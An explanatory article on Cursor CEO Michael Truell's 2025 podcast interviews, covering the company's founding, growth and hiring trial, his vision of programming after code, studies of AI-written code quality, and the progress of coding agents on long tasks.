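# Michael Truell's 2025 interview with Lenny Rachitsky: AI agents, taste and programming after code

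## What was Cursor in May 2025, and how had it grown and hired?

Cursor is a program for writing software with the help of artificial intelligence. Michael Truell, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark, four friends from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded its maker, Anysphere, in 2022. Most people also call the company Cursor. Truell became chief executive. According to *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he grew up in New York City, started coding at 11 to make his own mobile games, interned at Google at 18 and later dropped out of MIT.

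On 1 May 2025 Lenny Rachitsky, a former Airbnb employee who writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast on building products, published a 71-minute interview with Truell. By Rachitsky's count, it was only Truell's second podcast appearance. On the episode page, *The rise of Cursor* in Lenny's Newsletter, Rachitsky billed Cursor as the fastest-growing AI code editor in the world. On 11 June Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, released a 37-minute interview with Truell that covered many of the same topics.

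The phrase "superhuman agents" comes from Truell's conversation with Tan, in which he spoke, about eight minutes in, of "the task of making coding agents superhuman". Y Combinator's title for that episode, which appears in the podcast directory as Metacast's *Cursor CEO*, has "Superintelligent AI Agents" instead. In the Rachitsky interview, "Superhuman" appears only as the name of a product in a bundle for newsletter subscribers.

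Both hosts were admirers, and Rachitsky's page has a notice that he may be an investor in the companies he discusses. Nobody challenged Truell's answers on air. Most of the early history that follows is therefore Truell's own recollection of his company's success, and some details differed between tellings.

### Editors, models and agents

A code editor, or integrated development environment (IDE), is a program in which developers write, navigate, run and debug code. It is roughly a word processor for programmers. The most relevant one here is Visual Studio Code (VS Code), which Microsoft gives away and whose source code other companies may build on.

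A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as those behind Claude, GPT or Gemini. Cursor bought access to these models from the companies that made them. It also ran its own smaller custom models.

In May 2025, Cursor combined the two main ways developers used AI models, autocomplete and coding agents, in one editor. Autocomplete guesses what comes next as the developer types. If a programmer renamed a function in one file, for example, Cursor could propose edits to other files that still used the old name, and the programmer could accept each one with the Tab key. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as adding a password-reset page. Over many steps, it finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the program, then returns a diff, a record of the lines it added and removed.

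### The false start in mechanical design

Truell gave Rachitsky and Tan the same two reasons for starting a company. The first was GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, which the founders tried in its first beta version in 2021. They had all worked on AI in some form, and Copilot was the first AI product any of them found useful. The second was a run of papers from OpenAI and elsewhere on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall predictably as its size, training data and computing power increase. The founders took this to mean that AI would keep improving for some years even if researchers had no new ideas.

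Plenty of people were talking about making models, Truell recalled. Few were picking one kind of office work and asking what it would look like once the models matured. The founders went through the candidates, and coding was the obvious one. They passed over it because Microsoft already had Copilot and dozens of start-ups were chasing it. They wanted a field that was dull and uncompetitive, and settled on mechanical engineering. (The venture-capital firm a16z, an investor in Cursor, also lists an AI email client among the founders' early attempts.)

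The plan was a Copilot for computer-aided design (CAD), the software in which engineers draw parts in three dimensions. A model would track an engineer's work in a program such as SolidWorks and predict the next change to the shape. One version turned each action, such as drawing a circle, into a line of text resembling a command in a programming language, and the model had to predict the next line. Truell told Tan that this was hard for a language model because, to predict the next action, it also had to infer the part's current shape from the list of commands alone.

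Data was the bigger obstacle. The internet holds orders of magnitude less CAD work than code, and the models then available were poor at three-dimensional shapes, so the founders had to scrape designs and train models from the start. They also did not know the trade, and even after hundreds of interviews with engineers, as Truell remembered it, they did not understand engineers' daily work. He told Tan that three weeks in a job at an engineering firm would have served them better. Truell told Rachitsky that the effort lasted four months, but in a later talk, released as AI + a16z's *Michael Truell* (2026), he said six or seven.

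Some of it was useful later, because the team had learned to train and run models with more than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Few people outside the large laboratories were doing so at the time, and the available software needed heavy modification first.

They went back to coding because they liked it, and because they had watched the competition for most of a year and found it slow. Truell argued to Tan that if the founders believed what they said about scaling, all coding would pass through AI models within five years and the work itself would change. Getting there would take a series of jumps in both the models and the product. He said the existing companies were improving the current way of programming and did not seem to be aiming at a different one.

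Rachitsky concluded from this that a crowded market can still be the right one if the incumbents lack ambition, and Truell agreed. I would put less weight on it than they did.

Dozens of other start-ups were building AI coding tools in the same years, with access to the same models. Some were surely just as ambitious, but their founders were not interviewed on the podcast.

### Why a whole editor

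The usual way to add AI to an editor was an extension, which runs inside someone else's program and can change only what that program's maker allows. Cursor's founders built the whole editor instead. They reasoned that if AI was going to change what programmers do all day, the editor's interface would have to change too, probably several times, and an extension could not do that.

They had also heard a story about Copilot that suggested extensions were too limited. The GitHub team had needed changes to VS Code itself just to show a suggestion as grey "ghost text" ahead of the cursor, and getting those changes through the organisation was hard. Truell warned Tan that he had heard this second-hand. If such a small feature had run into the limits of extensions, Cursor would run into them constantly.

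Critics told the founders that programmers were too attached to their editors to switch. But the founders themselves had switched from Vim, a decades-old text-only editor, to VS Code just to get Copilot.

At first they wrote their editor from scratch, which meant rebuilding features programmers take for granted, such as support for many languages, error tracking, a built-in command line and connections to remote servers. After about five weeks they were using it full-time. They launched with it, but early users' feedback persuaded them to rebuild on VS Code, much as many web browsers build on Google's Chromium. Truell did not say what the feedback was. Starting from a copy of VS Code gives a company the ordinary features without having to build them, and it can still change any part of the program. It also makes the company somewhat dependent on Microsoft, a direct competitor.

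### Growth to May 2025

Cursor launched publicly about three months after the first line of code. Truell told Rachitsky that the founders had expected to build for a couple of hundred people for a long time, and that a rush of interest surprised them. He gave a different account at a company conference in June 2026. *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline* (Lake, 2026) reports him saying that the first two users disliked the product and that some early testers "ran away from us kicking and screaming". Both accounts can be true, since many people may try a tool and few keep using it. Truell conceded to Rachitsky that the three-month version "wasn't very good".

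A slow year followed. By the company's figures, Cursor reached $100 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription revenue expressed as a yearly rate, 20 months after launch and $300 million after about two years. Truell described the growth as a fairly consistent exponential, which feels slow while the numbers are small. ARR tripled in the roughly four months between those two milestones. If it had always grown at that pace, it would have been $33 million in month 16, $11 million in month 12 and under $4 million in month 8. This is only an illustration from two rounded figures, and the real growth was probably less steady, since Truell told Tan that it picked up after nine months to a year, once the team had worked through the details of the product and had its first custom models running.

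Anysphere had nearly 60 employees at the time of the Rachitsky interview and $300 million in ARR, or about $5 million per employee. Truell attributed this to a staff made up mostly of engineers, researchers and designers. He said many software companies with roughly 40 engineers would employ more than 100 people. ARR per employee doesn't measure profit, because ARR projects current subscriptions forward without subtracting costs, such as the computing Cursor had to pay for every time a customer used a model.

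In that slow year, the founders mostly used Cursor to build Cursor, a practice that software companies call dogfooding. Truell thought it protected them from the temptation in AI to optimise for demonstrations. A few well-chosen examples can make a video that looks revolutionary, but a tool people can use every day takes much more work on speed and reliability. Internal experiments therefore had to run in the editor, where colleagues could try them at once. The method suited Cursor unusually well because its builders were also its customers, a check the same four people had lacked in their earlier work on mechanical design.

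They neglected other things, especially sales and marketing. Their main measure was "paid power users", meaning paying customers who used the AI four or five days a week. Many internet companies track daily or monthly users, but those counts would have included people who were only curious. Truell wanted to know whether professionals relied on the tool for their work, and he wanted them to be paying because serving them cost real money. The team also tracked revenue and retention.

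Programmers can download an editor and judge it in an afternoon, and they talk to each other about their tools. Few products have buyers like that, so Cursor's example is weak evidence that a good product needs no sales staff. Cursor later built a sales team to serve large companies.

### Whom Cursor hired

Truell's main regret in the Rachitsky interview was about recruiting. About 53 minutes in, he said that many founders hire too fast, but "we actually hired too slow to begin with". Six weeks later he defended slow hiring to Tan, arguing that taking an extra six months over the first ten people helps a company go faster for years, because strong early employees attract others and object when a weak candidate comes along. The two remarks are consistent if the founders were right to set a high bar but searched poorly. Truell told Rachitsky something close to this, saying that they were not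 yet good at finding people or at interesting them in the job.

Part of the trouble was that they favoured very young candidates from famous schools with the usual prizes and credentials, and then found that some of their best early colleagues were well into their careers. The first ten or so people were generalists who could ship a product quickly and had also trained large models. Truell looked for curiosity and a willingness to experiment, since so much of the product did not exist yet, and for honesty to the point of bluntness. He also wanted calm people whose "highs aren't very high", because AI news arrives daily and little of it affects the business. He believed such people allowed the company to manage with few formal procedures, though he thought it needed a few more.

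The best candidates were rarely looking for work, so Cursor pursued some of them for years. In the a16z talk, Truell described flying across the world to see an engineer who had already turned Cursor down, only to be turned down again. Six months later, Cursor invented a dinner with researchers in San Francisco as a reason for him to visit, and he joined.

### The two-day project

Candidates first had technical interviews in which they could use no AI except autocomplete. Tan asked about this rule, which seems odd for a company selling AI tools. Truell said that programming without AI was still a good short test of skill and intelligence. He also did not want to lose excellent programmers who had never used the tools. Cursor could teach them on the job and learn from watching them use the product for the first time.

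Those who passed came to the office for two days. According to Truell in AI + a16z, each candidate got a desk, a laptop, a choice of three projects and a frozen, older copy of Cursor's code, ready to run. Candidates worked mostly alone, with some collaboration, and had four to six meals with the team. At the end they demonstrated their work and answered questions about it. Cursor did not use what they built.

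The company learned whether someone could find their way through a large unfamiliar codebase and finish something in it, which short coding puzzles do not show. It also saw what the person chose to build without a manager or a team, which mattered because Cursor expected its engineers to make product decisions. The meals showed whether the two sides wanted to be around each other. Candidates, in turn, spent two days seeing what the job would be like. Truell said the team was his only selling point in the early days, when few people had heard of the product and it was not very good.

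Truell had not expected the trial to last past the first few hires. He thought it lasted because it took less staff time than it seemed to. The projects came from a standing list, and interviewers spent about as much time over the two days as they would have in a half-day or a day of interviews.

The trial demanded more of candidates, since two days in an office is a lot to ask of someone with a job, small children or a home in another city. Truell told Tan that people applying to many technology companies at once would probably not agree to it, which he considered an advantage because it tested enthusiasm. But it will also turn away keen people who cannot spare the time. Judging candidates partly on whether staff want to share meals with them may also favour people who resemble the existing staff. Truell gave no figures on how those who passed later performed, and nobody can know how those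 who stayed away would have done.

By November 2025, when Founderboat's *We are in a market that's had an iPod moment* (2025) summarised the a16z talk, Cursor had more than 200 employees and was still running the trial for engineers and designers. Truell admitted that he had tried to abolish it himself. Adam Ward, Cursor's head of talent, told Rachitsky in August 2026 that the company did drop the trial for a while because it was expensive, but lost confidence in its hiring decisions and brought it back (*The playbook for building high talent density teams*, Lenny's Newsletter). Candidates could by then choose to do it on a Saturday. Dropping the trial was the nearest thing to an experiment on the method, although it measured the interviewers' confidence, not the new employees' performance.

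Recruiting had become more organised as well. Cursor had hired roughly its first 80 people without recruiters, then in 2025 bought Ward's recruiting firm, Growth by Design. Ward's team now listed perhaps 50 people for a role and courted them for weeks, months or years. Lake reported that Cursor had also hired many members of its users' group on the chat service Discord. The company had more than 300 staff in June 2026, two months before Cursor (2026) announced that its sale to SpaceX was complete.

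## What did Truell expect to replace code, and what did he mean by taste?

Rachitsky opened the interview with a phrase Truell had used before the recording, "what comes after code". Truell said Cursor's goal was a new type of programming where people describe as concisely as they can how software should work and look, and the computer does the rest. He contrasted this with two popular views of the future that he disagreed with.

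In the first picture, programmers carry on much as before, editing text in formal languages such as TypeScript, Go, C or Rust. Truell thought this was wrong because the models were going to get much better, though better models could simply help people write the same languages faster. He explained his reasoning further in his interview with Tan, where about ten minutes in he described much of programming as "human compilation". A compiler translates a programming language into instructions a processor can run, and Truell argued that programmers do a similar job by hand. They know what they want and could explain it to a colleague, but they have to write it for the computer as loops, if-statements and variables. Once models can fill in those details, people have much less reason to write them.

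In the second picture, people type requests to a bot, as if messaging an engineering department on Slack. Truell objected that a text box is too imprecise for anyone who wants full control. He told Tan that this would remain true even if the agent had the skill of an entire engineering department. Even if people write long, precise messages, a chat doesn't give them a lasting description of what the program does now, which they could read and correct.

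Truell expected people to work with a written version of the program's logic instead of code. About seven minutes into the interview on Lenny's Podcast, he said it would look more like English, or like pseudocode, the informal shorthand programmers use to sketch a program. It would be far shorter than the millions of lines of code underneath, and people could point at any part and edit it. He suggested to Tan that people might change visual details directly on the screen.

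Truell expected professional engineers to make this shift first, and gradually. He wanted changes to take effect quickly, without waiting weeks for an agent. Rachitsky suggested that the shift would begin within a year, and Truell did not object, but he gave Tan a range of five to ten years.

### A refund rule written three ways

A small invented example, which is not Truell's, makes the difference easier to see. A shop accepts returns for 30 days and keeps 15% of the price if the customer has opened the item. In the programming language Python, the rule might look like this:

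```python
def refund(order, today):
    if (today - order.delivered).days > 30:
        return 0
    if order.opened:
        return order.price * 0.85
    return order.price
```

As a chat request, it might be: "Let people return things within 30 days, but charge a bit if they've opened them."

As editable logic, it might be:

- Customers can return an item up to 30 days after delivery.
- If they have not opened it, refund the full price.
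- If they have opened it, refund the price minus 15%.

| Question | Chat request | Editable logic | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When do the 30 days start? | Undecided | On delivery | On delivery |
| What is the fee for an opened item? | Undecided | 15% | 15% |
| What is the refund on an opened $19.99 item? | Undecided | $16.99 or $17.00, depending on rounding | 16.9915 |
| What if the order has no delivery date? | Undecided | Undecided | The program stops with an error |

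With the chat request, the model has to pick a start date and a fee, and the shop's manager may not discover either until a customer complains. The manager can see the 15% in the editable logic and change it to 10%, but the logic still doesn't specify how to round or how to handle a missing delivery date. The code does both, though probably not in a way anyone intended. The manager could add a line about each, but every extra line makes the statement more like the code it was supposed to replace.

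### Does precision bring code back?

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argued that it always does, in the Haskell for all post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). Her example was Symphony, a program for managing coding agents, which OpenAI invites people to rebuild from a specification document. Much of that document consists of lists of database fields, formulas for retry delays and whole algorithms in pseudocode. Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony from it in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without errors, it made no progress on a test task that asked only for an empty code repository.

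More detail may not help either. YAML, a common format for configuration files, has a very detailed specification and a test suite, but Gonzalez noted that most programs that read it still don't fully conform to the specification.

Only part of this counts against Truell, because he had suggested that programming languages might evolve towards pseudocode. Symphony's specification was about a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program. Gonzalez considered that long, but checking a sixth as much text saves a lot of work. The failed build is stronger evidence against him, although it was a single attempt with one agent in a less common language. The agent also started from nothing, whereas Truell wanted people to edit the logic of existing programs.

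CodeSpeak, a company working on something close to Truell's idea, argues for a readable layer. Its founder, Andrey Breslav, created the Kotlin programming language, according to Audible's *The programming language after Kotlin*. In an older pitch, *Programming in plain English. At scale*, people wrote organised plain English and agents translated it into languages such as Python. The newer *Human intent is all that matters* describes a toolkit that collects requirements from a person's chats with an agent, links each one to the relevant code and checks it at every change. People then review the requirements a change affects instead of doing a full code review. These are the company's own claims for a product it has not fully launched.

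In the newer pitch, the code stays and the readable statement sits beside it. Someone then has to keep the statement up to date, or it soon stops matching the program. Drew Breunig, who released a software library without any code, came to a similar view. *Learnings from a No-Code Library* (Breunig, 2026) describes specification, tests and code as a triangle that developers have to keep in sync.

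Tests can make some plain statements exact without turning them into a full program. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* explains one method, in which a developer writes a property that must hold for every input and a tool tries thousands of random cases. For the shop, the property could be that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid. Properties have gaps too. The Imperial text's example checks that a sorting function returns its results in ascending order, which a function that threw away the whole list would pass.

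According to InfoQ's *when spec driven development pays off*, specifications help most on hard tasks with many constraints. On easier tasks, much of the apparent gain comes from the model reasoning before it writes, which it could do without a specification. O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* recommends a moderate approach, with some structure, examples and automatic checks.

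On this evidence, something like code is still needed wherever exact behaviour matters. A readable layer can be much shorter than the program if most details don't matter to anyone and the tool can identify the ones that do. The second condition is hard to meet, because a fraction of a cent is trivial on one refund but matters when an accountant has to reconcile a million refunds.

### Logic designers and taste

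Truell predicted that being an engineer would "start to feel like being a logic designer". A logic designer would spend more time on what a program should do and less on how it does it. Designers can already settle how a screen will look in Figma, a drawing tool for interfaces, before anyone builds it. Notes and drawings can only partly describe how a program behaves, and Truell said code was still the best representation available.

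When Rachitsky asked which skills would become more valuable, Truell named taste. People in software often use the word for visual things such as colours and smooth animations. Truell also used it for how the program works, and about 12 minutes in he defined taste as "having the right idea for what should be built". He admitted that the word might be "a little bit of a misnomer". In the refund example, it takes taste to see that a 15% fee may not be worth the customers the shop would lose.

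With taste defined this broadly, the prediction is almost a truism, because if building software becomes easy, deciding what to build will make up more of the remaining work. Truell made a stronger claim to Tan, that taste for what to build would never go away. His own account of how models learn gives a reason to doubt that.

Tan had just said that models lacked a clear sense of aesthetics. Truell replied that they were improving, because the companies training them collected examples and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. Enough people cared about good-looking software to justify the cost. The same method might work for decisions about what software should do, since companies like Cursor can see which suggestions their users accept. Models might also learn to choose a good refund policy, though this is probably harder than learning to design a good-looking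 page, because a policy's effects take months to appear and differ from shop to shop.

Truell thought taste would stay because Cursor is a tool for helping people make what they want. Gonzalez made the related point that an agent can't do much for people whose own thoughts are confused. Both are better reasons to think people will keep authority than to think their skill will still be needed. A model might propose a better refund policy than a shop's owner would, but the owner would still have to decide whether to adopt it. If the owner only has to approve good proposals, though, taste may not be the scarce and well-paid skill that Truell implied in his advice to engineers.

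Some people were already using agents for more than writing code. LeadDev reported on a study of Cursor users by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. In nearly two-thirds of first messages to the agent, users asked it to implement code. In others, they asked it to explain errors, interpret existing code or draw up a plan. Experienced programmers were more likely to ask for explanations and plans. Sarkar suggested that agents may be shifting the work from typing code to giving instructions about meaning, which is close to Truell's idea of a logic designer. But someone who asks an agent for a plan also lets it make some of the decisions.

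### Carefulness and vibe coding

Truell also expected engineers to need less carefulness, a skill he called incredibly important in 2025, but he said this change was still very far off. Rachitsky asked whether he meant vibe coding, or generating software with AI without reading or understanding the code.

Truell thought the two were related, but he had two objections to vibe coding as people practised it. The program soon grows too big for its owner to change, because the owner doesn't understand the details. The AI also makes many decisions that the user can't control, such as when the 30 days in the chat request start. A person with excellent taste therefore has no reliable way to apply it. He told Tan that he didn't recommend vibe coding for code that would last a long time, though a tiny start-up's code might last only weeks. AI was then writing 40% to 50% of the lines produced in Cursor,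 and professionals still read everything it produced.

He repeated the warning at a Fortune conference in December 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* that he compared vibe coding to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing about the wiring. He said each new floor on "shaky foundations" makes things more likely to start crumbling.

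The warning suits a company that sells to professionals. It also raises the question, awkward for Cursor, of whether its own customers' foundations were any better.

### What happened to code quality

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption from the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history, and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using Cursor.

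Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in the two groups. If warnings rose from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 120 in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be the extra 30 warnings. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They used a more elaborate version that allows for projects adopting Cursor on different dates.

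Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated checks for likely faults rose by about 30%, and cognitive complexity, a standard measure of how hard code is to understand, rose by about 42%. Both increases lasted. Duplicated code did not change significantly.

These are totals for whole projects, and bigger projects tend to have more warnings and more complexity. After He and colleagues allowed for size and other factors, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. The 9% is the better guide to whether the code itself was worse. The larger figures still matter to the people who maintain the projects, and in this sample higher complexity predicted slower development later. Complexity could not explain the whole slowdown, and the researchers suspected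 that some developers had stopped using Cursor.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same design to agents that submit whole changes on their own. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Projects new to AI tools added 77% more lines, while those that already used AI editors did not speed up significantly. Complexity had begun to rise in some projects before they adopted agents, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

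Warnings and complexity are only indirect signs of trouble, so other researchers followed code after projects accepted it. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones, but made corrective changes to agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had touched 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

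Xia and Miller found that agent-written code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's changes merged without review. The link only just reached statistical significance, and careless projects may differ in other ways.

Other results are more favourable to Cursor. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five agents and from humans. Projects reversed 11.4% of Cursor's accepted changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of those from humans, 6.1% from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% from Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, had new developers extend existing programs by hand and found no clear evidence that earlier AI assistance made the work faster.

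Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reran five published designs on 854,139 lines from 215 projects. The extra corrective work that Xia and Miller reported depended on how the researchers identified corrections. In most of the analyses, code from supervised agents, mainly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code.

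So the evidence does not show that AI-written code is generally worse. It also doesn't support the idea that professionals could already safely be less careful, and Truell had not claimed that they could. Most of these projects had human reviewers, so their results don't show how good code is when nobody reads it.

### Demand for engineers

Near the end of the interview, Truell predicted that companies would need more engineers even if computers do the compiling. He argued that even simple software is so expensive to make that most of what people would like never gets built. He had seen this in an early job at a biotechnology company, where the commercial tools were poor and the scientists wanted far more internal software than he had time to write. He expected that more of this software would get built if it were cheaper to make, and that professionals would still have to decide how it all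 worked.

Cheaper software leads to more jobs only if demand grows faster than productivity. Suppose AI lets each engineer produce *k* times as much and prices fall in proportion. The number of engineers needed then changes by a factor of *k*^(*e* − 1), where *e* is the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. If productivity doubles, an elasticity of 1.5 means about 41% more engineers, and an elasticity of 0.5 means about 29% fewer. Truell's biotechnology story suggests a high elasticity, though it is only one example.

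Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School have measured some of AI's effects on productivity, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. IT Brew reported that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases of finished software by only 20%. One of the researchers, Demirer, told MIT Sloan that people still have to step in for some technical tasks that AI does badly.

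The release figure is disappointing for anyone expecting a flood of new software, but fairly reassuring for engineers, because demand would have to grow by only a little over 20% to keep them all busy. However, releases vary enormously in size, and the study measured output, not jobs. Truell also spoke of engineers as one group, though total demand could rise while companies hired fewer beginners, whose small, well-defined tasks are often the easiest to give to an agent.

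### How much of this reached Cursor 3

In 2026 Cursor released an interface written from scratch around agents. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Truell and Asif said it lifts users to "a higher level of abstraction" but lets them look more closely when they want. A sidebar lists all of a user's agents, including those started from a phone or Slack. Agents running on Cursor's servers send back screenshots and demonstrations of their work. Users can still read and edit diffs, open files or switch to the older editor.

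Several parts of this fit what Truell told Rachitsky. The change came in steps, through a tool for professionals, and users kept access to the details. Truell had also said that people would want to let an agent work alone for a while, then pull its work back and continue quickly themselves. Cursor 3 lets them do this by moving an agent between Cursor's servers and their own computer. The screenshots and demonstrations help people judge what a program does before they read how it works.

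The announcement doesn't include the central piece of Truell's prediction, a short, editable statement of a program's logic, and people still review code. A user who starts an agent from Slack and checks the result later works much as people would in the chatbot future Truell rejected, although with better tools for inspection. Truell and Asif wrote that engineers were still "micromanaging individual agents".

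They also promised to keep investing in the older editor "until codebases are self-driving", whereas in May 2025 Truell had wanted the human to stay in control.

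## What stood between coding agents and superhuman ability, and how far have they come?

Truell advised giving the agents of 2025 small jobs. About 22 minutes into the interview on Lenny's Podcast, Rachitsky complained that AI was turning everyone into an engineering manager whose staff were "just not that smart" and needed constant checking. Truell replied that the customers who did best with AI were still fairly conservative, relying on autocomplete and limiting what they gave an agent. The most successful users specified a little, reviewed a little and repeated, instead of writing a long specification, letting the agent do everything and reviewing the result at the end.

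Splitting a job into smaller pieces can save time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a job would take a programmer eight hours, an agent gets it right half the time, and reviewing the agent's work takes two hours. If the programmer redoes failed work by hand, delegating the job takes an average of 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours. If the job is split into eight one-hour pieces, the agent gets each piece right nine times in ten, and reviewing still takes two hours in total, the average falls to 2 + 8 × 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 hours. An agent that got the whole eight-hour job right nine times in ten would also take up an average of 2.8 hours of the programmer's time, so splitting the job would save no time. The advice was good for agents that were unreliable on long jobs, but it helps less as they improve.

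Truell already made an exception for tasks that take few words to specify and are easy to check, such as many bug fixes. An agent could do those in the background.

He also suggested using a side project to find a model's limits, because a programmer can give the model tasks that are too hard and let it fail without harming anything important. He thought junior engineers relied on AI too much and senior engineers too little. Testing a model this way could correct both errors, although what engineers learn about its limits goes out of date with each new model.

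### Context windows

Six weeks later Tan asked whether the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was what held agents back on large programs. Truell agreed that it was one of several obstacles. He estimated that 10 million lines of code come to perhaps 100 million tokens, or ten tokens a line. Tan had just mentioned that usable windows of 2 million tokens had only recently appeared. A window that size holds 2% of such a codebase, or 200,000 lines, and one ten times larger would still leave out four-fifths of it. Truell added that reading so much text also has to be affordable.

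Cursor's approach was to select the most relevant 2%. The programmer Simon Willison described the method in May 2025, drawing on the company's security documentation. Cursor splits the files into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places text with similar meaning close together. When a user asks a question, Cursor embeds the question too, finds the nearest chunks and sends that code to the model. A later Cursor product page, *Turn ideas into code*, describes subagents that explore different parts of the codebase at the same time, which splits the reading across several context windows.

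Search works well when the relevant code resembles the question. It works less well when a change to the refund rule breaks a tax report that never mentions refunds. Truell told Tan that large projects move slowly because changing one thing breaks others. By late 2026 agents could navigate far more code than fit in their context windows, but they could still miss a connection that nobody had thought to search for.

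### Attention over long inputs

A model may take in a long text and still use it poorly. Truell expected this to be hard to fix because the companies training models had little good data with very long inputs.

Wilson Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, gave Cursor's account of the problem in practice. An agent working alone on a large job has to keep the overall goal and every detail of the current step in its context, so it either loses track of the goal or does the step badly. Cursor therefore divided the work. Planner agents break up the goal and never write code, so details don't fill their context, while each worker agent gets only one narrow piece. Lin suspected that saving context this way mattered more than running many agents at once.

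Dividing the job among agents is another way to handle a large codebase. No agent has to read all 100 million tokens, so nobody has to build a model that attends well to that many. But the planners have to divide the job correctly, and two of them may design the same thing in incompatible ways.

### A browser built by agents

Cursor had tested the arrangement in January 2026 by having agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* also describes earlier designs that failed. Agents of equal status shared a task file, and each had to lock it before claiming a task. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Removing the locks helped, but with no agent in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems.

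Splitting the agents into planners and workers solved most of this. At the end of each cycle, a third kind of agent, a judge, decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak.

A million lines of code shows effort, but outsiders could not easily tell at first whether the browser worked, because its automatic checks were failing and it came without build instructions. Cursor then added instructions. Willison (2026) reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post that borrowed Lin's title, that he followed them and got a working browser. Google's home page looked mostly right, except for unstyled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them. The tab's name was garbled, and a closing quotation mark appeared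 several times on Willison's own site. He was still impressed, having predicted only days earlier that someone would manage this by 2029.

Lin wrote in July that the browser "fell far short of polished software". By then Cursor had moved to a task that is easier to score, rebuilding the database program SQLite in the language Rust using only SQLite's documentation. Cursor gave the old and new systems the same models and the same amount of time, and scored the results with tests that the agents could not see. With the model Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80% of the tests in four hours. The old one went so badly wrong that Cursor paused it before the second hour.

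That is much better evidence than a line count, and a large improvement in six months. But few programs have documentation as thorough as SQLite's, and its source code is public, so it was very probably in the models' training data. A database that fails a fifth of its tests also needs a lot more work.

### Learning about an organisation

New employees gradually learn what their colleagues have already tried, whom to ask and which rules nobody follows. Truell called this continual learning and told Tan that the field had no great solution. He described the training that had improved models' visual taste as a hack around the problem. Such training is worthwhile only for skills that many customers want, so nobody would do it for the habits of one accounts department.

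By September 2026, Cursor's agents could at least keep shared notes. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* describes a Project as a long-running body of work with a coordinator agent and a set of shared files, where agents record what they learn about the code and the user's preferences. If one agent works out how to test a service, the others can follow its instructions.

By Cursor's count, its engineers who mainly used Projects merged six times as many pull requests, and new users merged 30% more. The 30% figure is probably a better guide to an ordinary user's gain. People choose Projects for work such as migrations, which consist of hundreds of similar changes, so the heaviest users would have had high counts anyway.

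Notes can preserve a decision and the reason for it, but they don't change the underlying model. Each agent therefore has to read the relevant notes again, which uses part of its context window. Someone also has to notice when a note is wrong.

### Longer tasks

Truell told Tan about an "amazing chart" of how long an AI could keep making progress on a task, which had risen from seconds to about an hour. He admitted he did not know where the numbers came from. The description fits the work of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, not the AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long skilled people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore fails half the tasks that take people an hour, and it may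 need only minutes for those it completes.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one about every four months. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The recent figures come from new, harder tasks, so the comparison with 2025 is approximate.

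This obstacle has the clearest record of progress of any that Truell named, at least on tasks with checkable answers. METR also tried models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

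Results from ordinary work are also much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

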